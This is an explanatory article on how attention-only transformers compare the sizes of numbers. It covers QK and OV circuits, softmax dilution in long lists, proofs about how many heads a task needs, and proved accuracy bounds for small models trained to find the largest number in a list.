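# How attention-only transformers represent relative magnitude comparisons between entities

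## Attention without MLP layers, and two senses of relative magnitude

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single symbols) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for coming next. An ordinary transformer has two types of layer. Attention layers carry information between positions in the sequence, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, also known as feed-forward layers, transform the vector at each position separately. An attention-only transformer has no MLP layers. Suppose it receives the tokens 7 and 3, then a marker that calls for an answer, and has to output the larger number. It has to compare 7 with 3 by moving vectors between positions and adding them together.

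### What one attention head computes

The network first replaces each token with a learned vector, its embedding. It then keeps one running vector per position, and every attention head (each layer has several, working in parallel) adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream, and the notation here follows that paper.

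Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. For position $i$ and each position $j$ up to and including it, a head computes an attention score:

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$$

Training sets the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Most implementations also divide the score by a constant. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

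The head's output at position $i$ is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, with two more learned matrices applied:

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The product $W_Q^\top W_K$ is the core of the QK circuit, the part of a head that scores how much one token attends to another. The product $W_O W_V$ is the core of the OV circuit, which determines what an attended token adds to the output. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the residual stream into logits, one number per vocabulary token. The model's answer is the token with the largest logit.

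For example, suppose that at the answer marker, the QK circuit gives the token 7 a score of 2, the token 3 a score of 0, and the marker itself a score low enough to ignore. The softmax then gives 7 a weight of 0.88 and 3 a weight of 0.12. If the OV circuit copies, so that an attended token raises its own logit, the logit for "7" rises by 0.88, the logit for "3" rises by 0.12, and the model outputs 7.

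In a one-layer model, multiplying in the embedding and unembedding matrices turns each circuit into a table with a row and a column for every token. Elhage and colleagues estimate that one such table has about 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000. In a toy model with only the numbers from 0 to 99 as its vocabulary, each table has 10,000 entries, which a person can inspect in an afternoon.

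Because the two circuits do separate jobs, what 3 contributes within a single layer depends only on 3 once the answer marker's attention weight on it is set. Elhage and colleagues found errors in their one-layer models that follow from this separation. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also favour "keep … in bay". In the comparison, 7 can shrink 3's contribution to that head's output only through the softmax, where a higher score for 7 leaves less weight for 3.

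### Where a comparison can happen

Elhage and colleagues suggest running a model once to record its attention weights, then running it again with those weights frozen. Ignoring normalisation, the frozen model uses only matrix products and additions at any depth, so its logits are a linear function of the tokens. For two input numbers $a$ and $b$ in fixed positions, each logit and each coordinate of the residual stream at the answer marker has the form $F(a,b) = f(a) + g(b) + c$.

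A function of that form always satisfies

$$F(7,3) + F(3,7) = F(7,7) + F(3,3)$$

because both sides contain the same terms. The function "larger of the two" violates it: the left side comes to 14 and the right side to 10. With its attention frozen, then, an attention-only model cannot hold the larger number as a value that a linear readout could recover. It can still answer correctly. Let the model attend equally to both tokens, and let the OV circuit add 7 units to the logit for "7" and 3 units to the logit for "3". After averaging, the logits are 3.5 and 1.5, and picking the largest gives 7. Here the comparison takes place in the final choice of the largest logit. In the earlier example, with weights of 0.88 and 0.12, the softmax inside the head had already done it.

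Most transformers also normalise each residual-stream vector before passing it to a layer, rescaling it by a factor that depends on the vector's length or spread. In *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026) prove that for any fixed attention pattern, the map from the normalised vectors to a layer's updates is linear. They list the softmax and the normalisations as the only nonlinear operations their networks apply at a position. They also show that when the sequence contains only one token, the softmax always gives it a weight of 1, and a network of $L$ layers reduces to a linear map modulated by $L$ scalars.

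Freezing attention patterns makes a model easier to analyze, but it can hide why the model attends where it does. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe how their earlier diagrams of a language model's computation froze these patterns. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, such a diagram showed the answer "B" flowing from the token "B", but not why the model attended to that option over the others. To explain this, they use the fact that the score $s_{ij}$ is bilinear, meaning linear in each of its two vectors separately. If each vector is a sum of interpretable parts, the score splits into a sum over pairs of parts, one from the attending position and one from the attended position. In a comparison task, choosing where to attend may be the whole computation, so an explanation limited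 to the OV circuit would miss it.

### Why researchers remove MLP layers, and what it costs

Elhage and colleagues left out MLP layers because attention heads posed new problems that they could study cleanly in isolation, and because they had made much less progress on MLP layers, whose activation functions block the linear analysis above. They called the omission a major weakness, since MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Kamath and colleagues have since reported significant progress in breaking MLP computation into interpretable steps. Removing MLP layers is still useful as an experimental control. *Is More Data Worth the Cost* (2026), a study of how a tiny model improves with more data, removes them partly so that any trend reflects attention more directly.

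How much removing MLP layers worsens prediction depends on what the experimenter does with the freed parameters. Ndubuaku and colleagues trained a 20-layer attention-only language model with 24 million parameters and compared it with standard transformers matched in three ways, measuring average prediction error in nats (natural-log units; lower is better). A standard model with the same 20 layers, and so 87 million parameters, had an error 0.47 nats lower than the attention-only model. One matched for training computation had an error 0.26 nats lower. One matched for parameter count, which limited it to 4 layers, had an error about 0.006 nats lower in two pairs of runs. In the third pair, the standard model became unstable late in training and had the higher error.

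Most of the remaining gap was in places where the preceding text does little to predict the next token. The attention-only model did better on a science quiz that supplies a supporting passage (74% against 66%) and worse on a word-prediction test that, for these models, required recall from the weights (11% against 13%). Before training another pair on ordinary web text, the team predicted a gap of 0.02 to 0.05 nats, and they measured 0.040. The models had at most 87 million parameters, and none of the tests was a comparison task. The split between using context and recalling facts may still be relevant, because comparing 7 with 3 requires both. The two tokens are in the context, but the fact that 7 outranks 3 has to be stored in the weights.

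In principle, softmax attention with linear transformations can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences on a closed, bounded domain. *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves this for two attention layers, and *Attention Mechanism, Max-Affine Partition, and Universal Approximation* (2025) proves it for one single-head layer with an attached linear layer. These are existence proofs, so we can infer little from them about what training finds. The basic construction of Hu and colleagues also begins with a linear map that the standard architecture lacks. This map stretches the input into a longer sequence, with one column for each step of a fine grid of possible output values.

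### Size and coefficient

"Relative magnitude" can mean two things here, and a reader who runs them together will misread most of the experiments.

Relative magnitude can mean how the entities themselves compare on some quantity, such as the numbers 7 and 3 or the heights of two mountains. *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose* (2022) includes a small attention-only model, with one layer and one head, trained to process commands about objects in a grid. In its learned table of query-key products, the column for the command word "big" has higher values for a blue square of size 4 than for one of size 1, so the model's scores reflect the sizes of the objects.

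Relative magnitude can also mean the relative size of the coefficients on the entities' vectors. If $a$ and $b$ are the vectors for two tokens, the sum $0.7a + 0.3b$ weights $a$ more heavily. The tokens may be letters or names with no size, and the unequal weights might encode only that $a$ came first.

A model can use either sense without the other. Suppose the task is to answer "first" or "second" according to which number is larger. One head could attend to the first number and add its value along some direction $d$, while another attends to the second number and subtracts its value along $d$. For 7 and 3 the result is $4d$, and a positive multiple means "first". The model has compared sizes, yet the result contains no weighted mixture of a 7-vector and a 3-vector. A model that instead marks the first item with a coefficient of 0.7 will store the sequence "3, 7" as $0.7\,v_3 + 0.3\,v_7$,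 giving the smaller number the larger coefficient. The two senses coincide in the example with weights of 0.88 and 0.12, where the head gave 7 the larger coefficient because 7 was the larger number. We therefore can't tell from unequal coefficients alone what the model is representing.

Coefficients can also be relative or absolute. Softmax weights are relative because they add up to one. A head that attends to only two tokens can therefore only produce a point on the line segment between their value vectors, and more weight on one means less on the other. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found an absolute code in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time into a single state vector. They trained the networks to repeat up to nine random symbols, and the smallest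 networks stored the token at each position at its own scale, like the layers of an onion. To test this, the researchers tried to change one symbol into another by adding the difference between two learned symbol vectors to the state, multiplied by a factor that depended on the position. In networks with 48 and 64 state dimensions, this edit produced the intended sequence 83% and 87% of the time, whereas edits that assumed a separate set of directions for each position never worked. The largest networks, with 1,024 dimensions, did have separate directions, and those edits succeeded every time.

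### Relations stored in directions and in coefficients

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, use the term relational composition for the way a network combines feature vectors to represent relationships between the things those vectors stand for. Their starting point is a common working assumption about neural networks, that an activation vector is a weighted sum of unit vectors, one per feature:

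$$x = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

When the $v_i$ are nearly perpendicular, the inner product of $x$ with $v_i$ recovers the coefficient $a_i$. Such a sum represents a set well but does not record order. For example, the sum of a duck vector and a capybara vector is the same whichever animal is sitting on the other. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) give an arithmetic example in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, where a plain sum cannot distinguish 4 − 7 from 7 − 4. Position vectors do not help if the network only adds them in, because the sum of $a$, $b$, "position 1" and "position 2" is the same for both orders.

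Additive matrix binding fixes this by changing the items' directions. It uses two different fixed matrices, $M_1$ and $M_2$, and represents the pair $(a, b)$ as $M_1 a + M_2 b$. Swapping the items now gives a different vector, and a later layer can recover the first item by taking inner products with the vectors $M_1 v_i$. McCoy and colleagues test a richer scheme, in which each item's vector is combined with a vector for its role, and find that it closely approximates the internal representations of seven large language models. When they edited a representation to move "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if it had read the altered sentence.

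A coefficient code keeps each feature's direction fixed and encodes order in the coefficients. It stores $(a, b)$ as $0.7a + 0.3b$ and $(b, a)$ as $0.3a + 0.7b$. If $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular unit vectors, the inner product with $a - b$ is 0.4 for the first order and −0.4 for the second, so a single linear readout recovers which came first. The code needs no extra directions, whereas binding with two matrices turns $m$ features into $2m$. However, it uses coefficients that might otherwise express how strongly each feature is present. This conflicts with the unweighted sums used by McCoy and colleagues, who reasonably assume that each concept in their tasks is either fully present or fully absent.

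The formula for a head's output allows both schemes. Two heads with different OV matrices, each attending to a different token, produce something close to matrix binding. Wattenberg and Viégas caution, however, that real attention layers add nonlinearities and that their matrices may be neither full-rank nor nearly perpendicular. One head attending to both tokens produces $W_O W_V(\alpha a + (1-\alpha) b)$, which is a coefficient code whenever $\alpha$ depends on the order. *Order by Scale*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports such a weighted sum in a trained attention-only model.

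### Tools for examining a trained model

A linear probe is a vector fitted on labelled examples so that its inner product with an activation predicts some property, such as a number's size. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Wattenberg and Viégas point to several studies in which the best vector for predicting a behaviour differed from the best one for changing it.

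Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a collection of vectors varies most. The embeddings of a set of numbers may lie in order along a line or curve when plotted on the first two or three of these directions.

Ablation removes a component, usually by replacing its output with zeros or with an average, and measures how much worse the model does.

Patching replaces a component's activation with that component's activation on a different input. If copying a head's output from a run on "3, 7" into a run on "7, 3" flips the answer from "first" to "second", that output carries the information that decides the comparison.

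A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned directions, called latents. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) cautions that even when latents add up neatly, their effects on later layers may reinforce, suppress or depend on one another. With coefficient codes, an analyst who records only which latents are on cannot distinguish $0.7a + 0.3b$ from $0.3a + 0.7b$. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* reports that some latents in a toy model reflect the order of the inputs in their activation values as well as in whether they are on.

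## How softmax attention compares sizes, and what limits it

The softmax lets an attention head compare two numbers, because it turns a difference between scores into unequal weights. Suppose each number's embedding contains its size multiplied by a unit vector $u$, and the QK circuit turns the answer marker's vector into $b\,u$ for some positive constant $b$. The marker's attention score for a number is then $b$ times the number's size. If the marker attends only to two numbers A and B, with sizes $s_A$ and $s_B$, the weight on A is

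$$\frac{e^{b s_A}}{e^{b s_A} + e^{b s_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(s_A - s_B)}} = \sigma\big(b(s_A - s_B)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when its input is 0. With $b = 2$ and sizes 5 and 3, the input is 4 and the weight on the 5 is 0.98. With sizes 5 and 4, the weight on the 5 drops to 0.88.

The weight depends only on the difference in size, so 105 against 103 also gets 0.98. If the embeddings stored the logarithm of size instead, the weight would be $s_A^b / (s_A^b + s_B^b)$, which depends on the ratio. Then 5 against 3 would get 0.74, and 105 against 103 only 0.51.

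If the OV circuit copies, the head outputs $0.98\,v_5 + 0.02\,v_3$, so the sizes of the entities set the sizes of the coefficients.

### Answering "is the first larger?"

Copying suits a task that asks for the larger number itself. To answer "first" or "second", the model has to combine size with position.

A single head can do this if it attends by size and copies position. Its OV circuit ignores which number it is reading, and writes +1 along a direction $d$ for the first position and −1 for the second. For the input "5, 3" with $b = 2$, the output along $d$ is 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. For "3, 5" it is −0.96, and the sign gives the answer. In general the output is

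$$\frac{e^{b s_1} - e^{b s_2}}{e^{b s_1} + e^{b s_2}}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sizes of the first and second numbers. The head is in effect subtracting one exponential from the other, and the exponentials have the same order as the sizes.

Two heads can compare the numbers without attending by size, using the method in the previous section. One head adds the first number's size along $d$, and the other subtracts the second's. Both heads attend by position, so their attention patterns are the same for every input, and the comparison still works if the patterns are frozen. With the head that attends by size, freezing the pattern from "5, 3" and then swapping the numbers would leave the answer as "first", which would now be wrong.

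One head that attends only by position cannot subtract like this, because softmax weights are positive. Let $\alpha$ and $1 - \alpha$ be its fixed weights on the two positions, and let $f(x)$ be what its OV circuit writes along $d$ for the number $x$. Apart from a constant, the output is $\alpha f(x_1) + (1-\alpha) f(x_2)$, and the model answers "first" when this exceeds some threshold. With the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the right answer is "first" for "3, 2" and "second" for "1, 2", so $f(3)$ must be greater than $f(1)$. But the right answer is also "first" for "2, 1" and "second" for "2, 3", so $f(1)$ must be greater than $f(3)$, which is a contradiction.

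This argument holds only if token and position embeddings add. If an earlier layer has combined them, the OV circuit can write $s$ for a number in first place and $-s$ for the same number in second place. A model that answers at the second number's position can also avoid this limit, because the residual stream there already contains that number and the head only needs to bring in the first.

### Long lists dilute the largest item

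Lists cause trouble that pairs do not. Take $b = 2$ and a list of one 5 and nine 4s. The weight on the 5 is

$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + 9e^{8}} = \frac{1}{1 + 9e^{-2}} \approx 0.45$$

The nine 4s share the other 0.55. Because they are all the same token, their contributions add up in a single logit, and a head that only copies will output 4. For the head to output 5, the 5's score must exceed that of each 4 by more than $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. With $n-1$ copies of the runner-up, the gap must exceed $\ln(n-1)$.

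The OV circuit can help a little. If it raises each number's logit in proportion to the number's size, the 5 gets 0.45 × 5 = 2.25 and the 4 gets 0.55 × 4 = 2.20, so the model correctly answers 5. This has the same effect as adding $\ln(5/4)$, or 0.22, to the score gap, but adding a tenth 4 to the input is enough to make the model answer 4 again.

Comparing two numbers in a long context is more robust than picking the maximum of a long list. If the other tokens write nothing along $d$, they take attention weight from both numbers and shrink the size-attending head's output, but they don't change its sign. The answer then stays the same as long as nothing else in the model writes much along $d$.

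Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that dilution eventually affects every softmax head whose scores stay within fixed bounds. If the highest and lowest scores differ by $\delta$, no item in a list of $n$ can get a weight above $e^{\delta}/n$. Scores stay within fixed bounds in a transformer with a finite set of possible input vectors, so every head must spread its attention out once the list is long enough.

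How soon this happens depends on $\delta$. The team fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, and found an average spread of 5.69 across the model's heads. A head with that spread can put at most 7% of its weight on any one of the 4,000 tokens. A head with the widest spread, 14.78, could put more than 99% of its weight on one token.

They also trained a network with one attention head, and MLPs before and after it, to output a feature of the largest item in a set. Training used sets of up to 16 items. Accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16 items, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384.

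Dilution is only part of the explanation. Veličković and colleagues note that the highest score sometimes goes to the wrong item, and sharper attention then makes matters worse. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) includes a replication that gives a rough idea of how much each problem contributes. At 4,096 items, the softmax network was right 17.6% of the time. Reading its attention weights "cold", so that only the top score counts, raised this to 36.3%, so most answers were still wrong. The same paper introduces a layer without softmax that compares items directly with each other and picks the one that no other item beats. After training on sets of 5 to 16 items, this layer was wrong on at most 0.05% of sets, even when each set held 16,384 items.

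A model that keeps the softmax can raise $b$ instead. Dividing all scores by a smaller constant, known as the temperature, has the same effect. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025), softmax models on a maximum-finding task scored 24.1% on the longest lists at a standard temperature and 43.4% at a very low one. Any fixed value of $b$ still fails at some length, so the more thorough remedy is to let $b$ grow with the list. Suppose $b = \gamma \ln n$ and the largest item leads every other by at least one unit of size. Its weight is then at least

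$$\frac{n^{\gamma}}{n^{\gamma} + n - 1}$$

With $\gamma = 1.5$, this is 0.78 for 10 items and 0.99 for 10,000. With $\gamma$ below 1, it falls towards zero as the list grows.

*Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar threshold in a simplified attention layer whose query, key and value matrices are all the identity. Each token has a score of 1 with itself and $\rho$ with every other token, before the layer multiplies all scores by $\gamma \ln n$. As sequences grow, attention becomes uniform if $\gamma$ is below $1/(1-\rho)$, while above that value each token attends only to itself and the layer passes no information between tokens. This result offers a justification for existing methods such as Qwen, SSMax and SWAN-GPT, which multiply scores by a factor proportional to $\log n$, and YaRN, which uses $(\log n)^2$. The analysis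 concerns whether tokens' vectors collapse together, so it supports the logarithmic rate but doesn't establish which $\gamma$ a comparison task needs.

*Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (Hsu and Xu, 2026) gives an explicit construction for finding the exact minimum or maximum of a list of $n$ whole numbers from 1 to $M$. Each number gets a value vector of +1s and −1s with about $8 \ln M$ entries, chosen so that any two vectors differ in at least a quarter of their entries. Each number's attention score is $b$ times the number for a maximum and $-b$ times the number for a minimum, where $b$ is roughly $2\ln n$ plus the logarithm of the number of entries in each vector. The maximum or minimum then gets nearly all the attention weight, however many copies of other numbers the list contains, and a linear readout identifies it.

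### What a single head cannot compare

Raising $b$ does not remove every limit. *How many attention heads do you need to do XOR* (Viswanathan, 2026) shows that one attention head with a linear readout cannot tell whether two bits differ, whatever its width or embeddings.

The proof takes the readout's value on the input $(x_1, x_2)$ and multiplies it by the softmax denominator. The denominator is positive, so the sign stays the same. What remains is a sum with one term per token, so it has the form $G(x_1, x_2) = f(x_1) + g(x_2) + c$. It follows that

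$$G(0,1) + G(1,0) = G(0,0) + G(1,1)$$

A correct readout would make the left side positive and the right side negative, but the two sides are equal. The same identity held for frozen attention in the previous section, although here the attention weights can change with the input. The identity does not rule out a readout for "Is the first larger?", because $e^{b s_1} - e^{b s_2}$ is already a sum of the permitted form. One head can therefore compute which of two numbers is larger, but not whether they are equal.

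Two attention heads can detect whether two bits differ. One head gives a score of 1 to each 0, the other gives a score of 1 to each 1, and all other scores are zero. Each head outputs the total attention weight on the tokens it matches. If the bits are equal, one head outputs about 0.84 and the other outputs zero. If they differ, each head outputs about 0.58, for a sum of about 1.15. The sum is larger when the bits differ because a second matching token adds less weight to a head than the first.

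The same obstruction applies to checking the order of a longer sequence. Suppose the model reads three bits and then a separate answer marker, and must decide whether the bits are in ascending order, with ties allowed. For one head, $G(0,0,0) + G(1,1,1)$ must equal $G(0,1,0) + G(1,0,1)$. The strings on the left are in order and those on the right are not, so one head with a linear readout fails at length three.

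If the string length is fixed, a one-layer transformer with one attention head and an output MLP can check whether a bit string is ordered, meaning that no 1 comes before a 0, because the MLP could memorise the answers. *Transformer Heads Looking for Order* (van Doornmalen, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2026) proves that no such transformer of fixed size can do this for strings of every length, but that one with two heads can.

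The limit on one head again comes from the softmax denominator. With one head, every coordinate of the output is a ratio of two linear functions of the bits, and all the coordinates share the same denominator. Multiplying by it turns the whole model, including the MLP, into a fixed number of linear inequalities, but separating ordered strings from the rest takes more and more inequalities as the strings get longer. Two heads have two denominators, and multiplying by both leaves products of bits, which aren't linear, so the argument no longer applies.

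In the two-head construction, one head finds the last 0 and the other finds the first 1. For a string of length $n$, with bit $x_i$ at position $i$, their scores are

$$in - x_i n^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad x_i n^2 - in$$

For the string 00111, the first formula gives the two 0s scores of 5 and 10 and the three 1s scores of −10, −5 and 0, so that head attends to position 2, the last 0. The other head attends to position 3, the first 1. Each head copies the position it attends to, and the MLP checks that the first 1 comes directly after the last 0. The highest score exceeds the next by at least $n$, far more than the $\ln n$ needed to overcome dilution. For strings with both symbols, the sign of the difference between the two positions would be enough, without an MLP. Strings of all 0s or all 1s need separate treatment because one of the two positions does not exist.

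Their work builds on two results for attention-only models. *Two (Narrow) Heads Are Better Than (An Arbitrarily Wide) One* (Tesfaye, Kujawa and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which the model receives a pair of items, then a selector token, then a fixed marker. It must output the first item if the selector is 1 and the second if it is 2. Two heads can always do this, but one head cannot if the permitted pairs contain a cycle, such as when both "A, B" and "B, A" can occur.

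If the pairs all follow one ranking, such as smaller number first, one head is enough because it can use rank as a substitute for position. In the construction by Tesfaye and colleagues, the first item gets slightly more attention, so it is selected by default. The selector 2 raises every item's logit by an amount that grows with its rank, enough to put the second item ahead. More generally, if at most $m'$ of $m$ pairs fit a single ranking, the lowest possible error rate for one head is $1/2 - m'/(2m)$. This is 25% when every pair occurs in both orders. In their training experiments, gradient descent reliably found one-head solutions for pairs without cycles and two-head solutions for the rest. On pairs with cycles, one-head models struggled to reach even the lowest error possible for one head.

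The result matters for how one words a comparison task. Suppose a token before the fixed marker asks for the "larger" or the "smaller" number. If the answer is the number itself, one head can cope: "larger" raises the logits of big numbers, and "smaller" raises those of small ones. If the answer is "first" or "second", one head cannot, because

$$G(5,3,\text{larger}) + G(3,5,\text{smaller}) = G(3,5,\text{larger}) + G(5,3,\text{smaller})$$

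and the left side should give "first" while the right side should give "second". The difficulty disappears if the model answers at the question word itself, since that word can then reverse the sign of $b$. Hsu and Xu make a similar point about the selector task, where the impossibility no longer holds if the model gives its output at the selector's position.

*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) extends the denominator argument to any number of heads. It proves that $k$ heads can compute parity (whether a string contains an odd number of 1s) for $k$ bits but not for $k+1$, even with extra width or precision. Clearing $k$ denominators produces products of $k$ factors, and each factor depends on at most one bit. With $k+1$ bits, every product is therefore unaffected by at least one of them. Flipping that bit changes the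 parity but not the product, so each product has the same total over odd strings as over even strings.

Many size comparisons need far fewer heads than parity, which is not itself a comparison of sizes. For example, one head can compare two numbers written in binary, because a weighted sum of their bits, with positive weights for one number and negative weights for the other, already has the right sign. Rajaraman and colleagues show that $2^n$ heads are enough for any yes-or-no function of $n$ bits, and that almost all such functions need at least on the order of $2^n/n^2$. One attention-only layer with enough heads can therefore make any comparison over a finite set of inputs.

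Adding heads can also help when one head would be enough in principle. Hsu and Xu ask for a single representation from which one linear readout gives the minimum of a list and another gives the maximum. Two heads can do this efficiently, one for each. With one head, and a range of possible numbers of at least about $n^2$, either the dimension or the precision of the value vectors must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{n}$. This is because, however attention weights are assigned to $M$ numbers, about $\sqrt{M}$ of them can be chosen so that the weights only rise or only fall as the numbers increase. In a list drawn from these, the smallest number gets relatively little attention if the weights rise, and the largest does if they fall. That number's value vector must then differ enough from all the others to compensate.

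### Attention heads that imitate MLP neurons

The head-count theorems apply to a single layer. With more layers, an attention-only model can reproduce what MLP layers do. Huben and Morris (2023) prove in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* that one attention head can implement one MLP neuron, using the same sigmoid as the comparator above.

The neuron's input $x$ is a linear function of the residual stream at one position. The head attends only to that position, with a score of 0, and to an added "bias" token, with a score of $-x$, so the attention weight on the position is $\sigma(x)$. The OV circuit copies $x$ from the position and nothing from the bias token, so the head outputs $x\,\sigma(x)$. This function, SiLU, is a common activation in MLP layers, and rescaled versions of it closely approximate ReLU and GeLU.

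The conversion needs one head for every neuron. GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 96 heads per layer, would need 49,152 more in each layer. Each added head also needs an unusual restriction on where it can attend. Huben and Morris show that the weights can encode this restriction to any desired accuracy, but they expect the very large values this requires to interfere with training.

So if a transformer with MLP layers of this kind can make a comparison, an attention-only transformer with enough heads and layers can too. A claim that a comparison is "impossible without MLPs" therefore has to specify the number of layers and heads. For example, one head with a linear readout cannot compute whether two bits differ, but adding an MLP, a second head in the same layer, or another attention layer whose heads replace the MLP's neurons would fix this.

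## Picking the larger item: models that find maxima and sort lists

The theorems in the previous section concern what attention heads can compute, not what models learn in training. Models trained to output the largest number in a list learn a simple solution, in which the QK circuit scores numbers by size and the OV circuit copies the number with the highest score. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) reported this solution in all 151 models they trained on the task and used it to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy.

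Sorting requires a model to repeatedly find the next number. Researchers have found two methods that single-head models use to do this. In one, the head compares numbers in its attention weights, while in the other it attends almost evenly to the whole list and compares numbers in the OV circuit's output.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Each of the 151 models has one layer with one attention head, a residual stream of 32 dimensions, and no normalisation. The vocabulary is the whole numbers from 0 to 63. A model takes four of them as input and outputs its answer at the position of the fourth, without a separate answer marker. Gross and colleagues trained each model on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible sequences. Average accuracy over all of these sequences was 99.92%.

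If we ignore position, the QK circuit is a table of attention scores, with a row for each number the model can attend from and a column for each number it can attend to. Scores should rise from left to right along each row, so that larger numbers get more attention. The rows should also be alike, because the model always attends from the last number, and the ranking of the four numbers does not depend on which one came last.

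The learned tables come very close to this. A table has rank one if all its rows are multiples of a single row. Singular value decomposition splits any table into rank-one parts and gives each a singular value measuring its strength. In these models, the strongest part has a singular value of about 7,800, and the next strongest about 13. The strongest part is almost the same for every attending number, and its scores rise steadily with the size of the attended number.

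On average, the score rises by 1.236 for each step in size, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention weight as the number just below it. In the notation of the previous section, the trained value of $b$ is about 1.24. This is barely enough for lists of four. Dilution is worst when the maximum appears with three copies of the next number down, and the score gap must then exceed $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, for the maximum to get more than half the weight. A gap of 1.236 gives it 53%.

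Position contributes little to the scores. When Gross and colleagues removed its contribution, average accuracy was essentially unchanged at 99.93%. The models therefore find the maximum using the size of the numbers, not their place in the sequence. A larger number gets a larger coefficient in the head's output, so the two senses of magnitude coincide here.

The OV circuit forms a second table, which gives the amount that each attended number adds to each logit. The entry for a number's own logit is on average 21.7 higher than the others in its row, so the head copies what it attends to. Copying fails for numbers up to about 6, for which some other logit gets a larger boost. This hardly affects accuracy, because all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of sequences. The rarity of these sequences also suggests that training provided little signal to correct the failure.

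### From an explanation to a proved accuracy

Researchers usually test an explanation like this by ablating the parts of the model that it leaves out. Gross and colleagues instead asked how much accuracy they could prove using the explanation. Each proof consists of a program that takes the model's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

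The longest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million sequences. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model, but it takes about $2^{47}$ operations.

A much shorter proof uses the model's division into a QK circuit, an OV circuit and a direct path, which carries the last number's embedding straight to the logits. Suppose the largest number and the last number are fixed, and the two remaining places hold $x$ and $y$. Take the right answer's lead over some wrong answer, and multiply it by the softmax denominator, as in the one-head theorems above. If we ignore position, the result $L(x,y)$ is a sum with one term per token, so

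$$L(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[L(x,x) + L(y,y)\big]$$

If the right answer scores highest when both positions hold $x$, and also when both hold $y$, it must score highest when they hold one of each. The program therefore only has to check sequences with at most three distinct numbers. It accounts for position by assuming the least favourable order. The check takes about $2^{25}$ operations, roughly four million times fewer than checking every sequence. It proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

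Even shorter proofs use the finding that attention scores depend almost entirely on the size of the attended number. The program picks a gap, groups all numbers at least that far below the maximum, and assumes the worst OV behaviour found in the group. It counts the model as wrong on near-ties, where the runner-up is closer to the maximum than the gap and the model's attention is least decisive.

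| Proof | What it uses | Approximate operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | Nothing about the mechanism | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Separate QK, OV and direct paths | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also, that scores depend on size | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Low-rank QK | Also, that the score table is nearly rank one | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% |
| Low-rank QK and direct path | Also, that the direct path is nearly low-rank | $2^{21}$ | 61.0% |

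Running the model on every sequence gives its true accuracy, so the gap between that figure and the proved bound of 70.2% reflects what the explanation leaves out, together with slack in the worst-case reasoning. Slack can arise when a program needs the minimum of $f(x,y) + g(y,z)$ but can vary only two quantities at a time. If it minimises $f$ and $g$ separately, it may use a different value of $y$ in each, which no real input could do. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by first moving the average of $g$ over $z$ into the term with $f$. Without this step, the sub-cubic bound falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

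The researchers also propose using these bounds to grade explanations. They tried 102 proof strategies, many of which treat the score table as exactly rank one. For a given strategy, the bound tended to be higher for models whose tables were closer to rank one. In the clearest case, the ratio of the first two singular values accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound between models. Across strategies, the relationship reverses, because proofs that use more of the explanation also discard more of the model's detail. A bound therefore helps grade an explanation only when compared with bounds from proofs of similar length.

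Two obstacles stopped the proofs from getting shorter. The first is how small errors combine. The score table is a product of several matrices, each close to a simpler one. But if the program uses the simpler matrices, it must assume that their errors reinforce one another as much as possible, which makes the bound useless. The second obstacle is the OV table. The researchers could describe what it does, but not how 32 dimensions suffice to copy 64 different numbers, so every proof has to multiply the table out in full.

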